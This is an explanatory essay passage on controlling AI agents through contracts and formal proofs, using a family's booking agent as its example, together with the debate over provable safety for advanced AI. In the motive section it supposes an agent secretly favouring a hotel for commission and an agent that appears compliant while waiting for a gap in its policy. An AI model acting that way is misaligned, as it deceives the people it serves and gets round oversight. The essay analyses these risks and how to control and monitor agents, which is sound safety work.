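for every recipient r: r has not received both the address and the dates

But this rule doesn't help if the courier gets the address, a taxi company gets the dates, and the two companies share their data. The family would need a stricter rule that treats the companies as one recipient, or would have to keep one of the two facts private.

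Combined effects also matter when several agents act at once. Suppose the family can afford 3,000 EUR in total but hires two agents under separate contracts, each with a limit of 2,000 EUR. Both agents can stay within their limits and together spend 4,000 EUR. A shared record would solve this. With b₁ and b₂ for the amounts each agent has committed, the condition is:

b₁ + b₂ ≤ 3,000

Ciliberto and colleagues use the same arithmetic for two payment providers that share a budget. Their paper covers only one acting agent, and they leave several agents that share resources to a second paper.

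Agents that belong to strangers may have no shared record. If 500 agents each reserve rooms at three hotels as a precaution, a town could appear full even though every agent has kept to its contract. The hotels would have to prevent this with a rule of their own, such as a deposit for each reservation. Certificates can also make some combined effects worse. If several hotels signed a contract never to charge less than 200 EUR a night, the Airlock would enforce their price-fixing as reliably as it enforces the family's budget. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for contracts that could harm outsiders.

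Most of the contract's protection ends when the contract closes. The spending limit continues to hold if nobody can issue new payment instructions and the provider keeps later charges within the recorded amounts. But the agency could remember that the family spent its whole budget and quote a higher price next year. A broader policy could require the Airlock to delete the agent's working data, and attestation could show that the approved deletion program was running, but agency employees who had read the log would still know what it said.

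Motive is the hardest of these to cover. Suppose the Belvedere and an equally good hotel both qualify for 200 bookings, and the agent chooses the Belvedere 170 times. An agent with no preference would choose it about 100 times, and very rarely more than 120. These figures strongly suggest favouritism, but they don't show whether the agent favours the Belvedere for its commission or for something else, such as its breakfast. Finding out would require inspecting the agent's instructions, or its reasoning if that is legible and faithful.

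An agent's motives help predict what it will do in situations the policy doesn't cover, even though the family may not care why it makes a harmless choice. An honest agent and one that is waiting for a gap in the policy could have identical records of valid certificates. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that monitoring an agent can help reveal risks the contract omits, although their guarantee doesn't depend on monitoring.

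### The dispute over provable safety

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could control AI far more capable than a booking agent. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. They reason that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

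Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to physical equipment. They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesiser and drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage. People would write the specifications with help from AI. The programs that came with proofs would generally be ordinary code, which AI would produce from useful methods it had discovered, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network, and the researchers then proved that the algorithm worked for all numbers.

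Doubts about this kind of plan predate the 2023 paper. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. This seems a minor concern for most practical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require a system to stay within them. They acknowledge a more serious difficulty, that physics can't predict whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells.

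Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader proposal, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier might prove that the system always meets the specification, or only that the probability of failure is below some limit. In either case, the guarantee is only as good as the model. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of good models, but engineers achieved that improvement without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

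The most detailed criticism, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that no machine in use today comes with a proof that it will behave well there. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but didn't prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

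Dickson doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats accurately enough. He argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

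A reader replied to Dickson's post that he attacks a more ambitious plan than Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine could meet that specification by comparing each order with a list, without simulating a human body. The objection is fair, but a list of known pathogens might miss a newly designed one. Dickson can also point to a more ambitious goal in the same paper, which is to keep the risk of harmful applications below a set limit. The disagreement is therefore partly about which policy a proof needs to cover.

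Proofs about people can sometimes do without accurate predictions of what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the system is safe for every behaviour in a set of possible ones. The travel contract does this for hotels by assuming that each one could charge any amount up to the payment limit. Ciliberto and colleagues present their system as a development of this approach in which the model includes only what the contract needs.

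This works because the payment provider can limit the worst outcome. It works badly for one of Dickson's examples, a chatbot that must never contribute to misinformation. Readers can quote even a true statement out of context, so a model that allowed for everything they might do would always include some harm, and no proof could succeed unless the chatbot said almost nothing.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong. Second, they argue that to pose a serious danger, an AI must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an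 attacker needs only one that works.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Inference proofs and attestation can now partly establish this for the chatbot. A DNA synthesiser still needs physical inspection, or hardware that reliably detects tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them, but people would have to inspect those sensors too.

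Dickson also predicted that AI would help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world or writing specifications. The evidence so far mostly supports him. AI has become much better at writing proofs, but Klaus and colleagues still relied on people to decide what to prove. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, a model gained nothing from writing its own specifications. Both results concern software, which is much easier to describe precisely than a human body.

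Even if provable safety is possible, developers may not choose it. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software, but argues that such software couldn't compete with generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is global regulatory standards that prevent powerful hardware from running any program without a proof. In his talk, Tegmark proposes a less strict rule, a ban on AGI that has no "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compares it to the rules for selling medicines. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which can estimate how often a medicine causes harm but can't prove that it never will.
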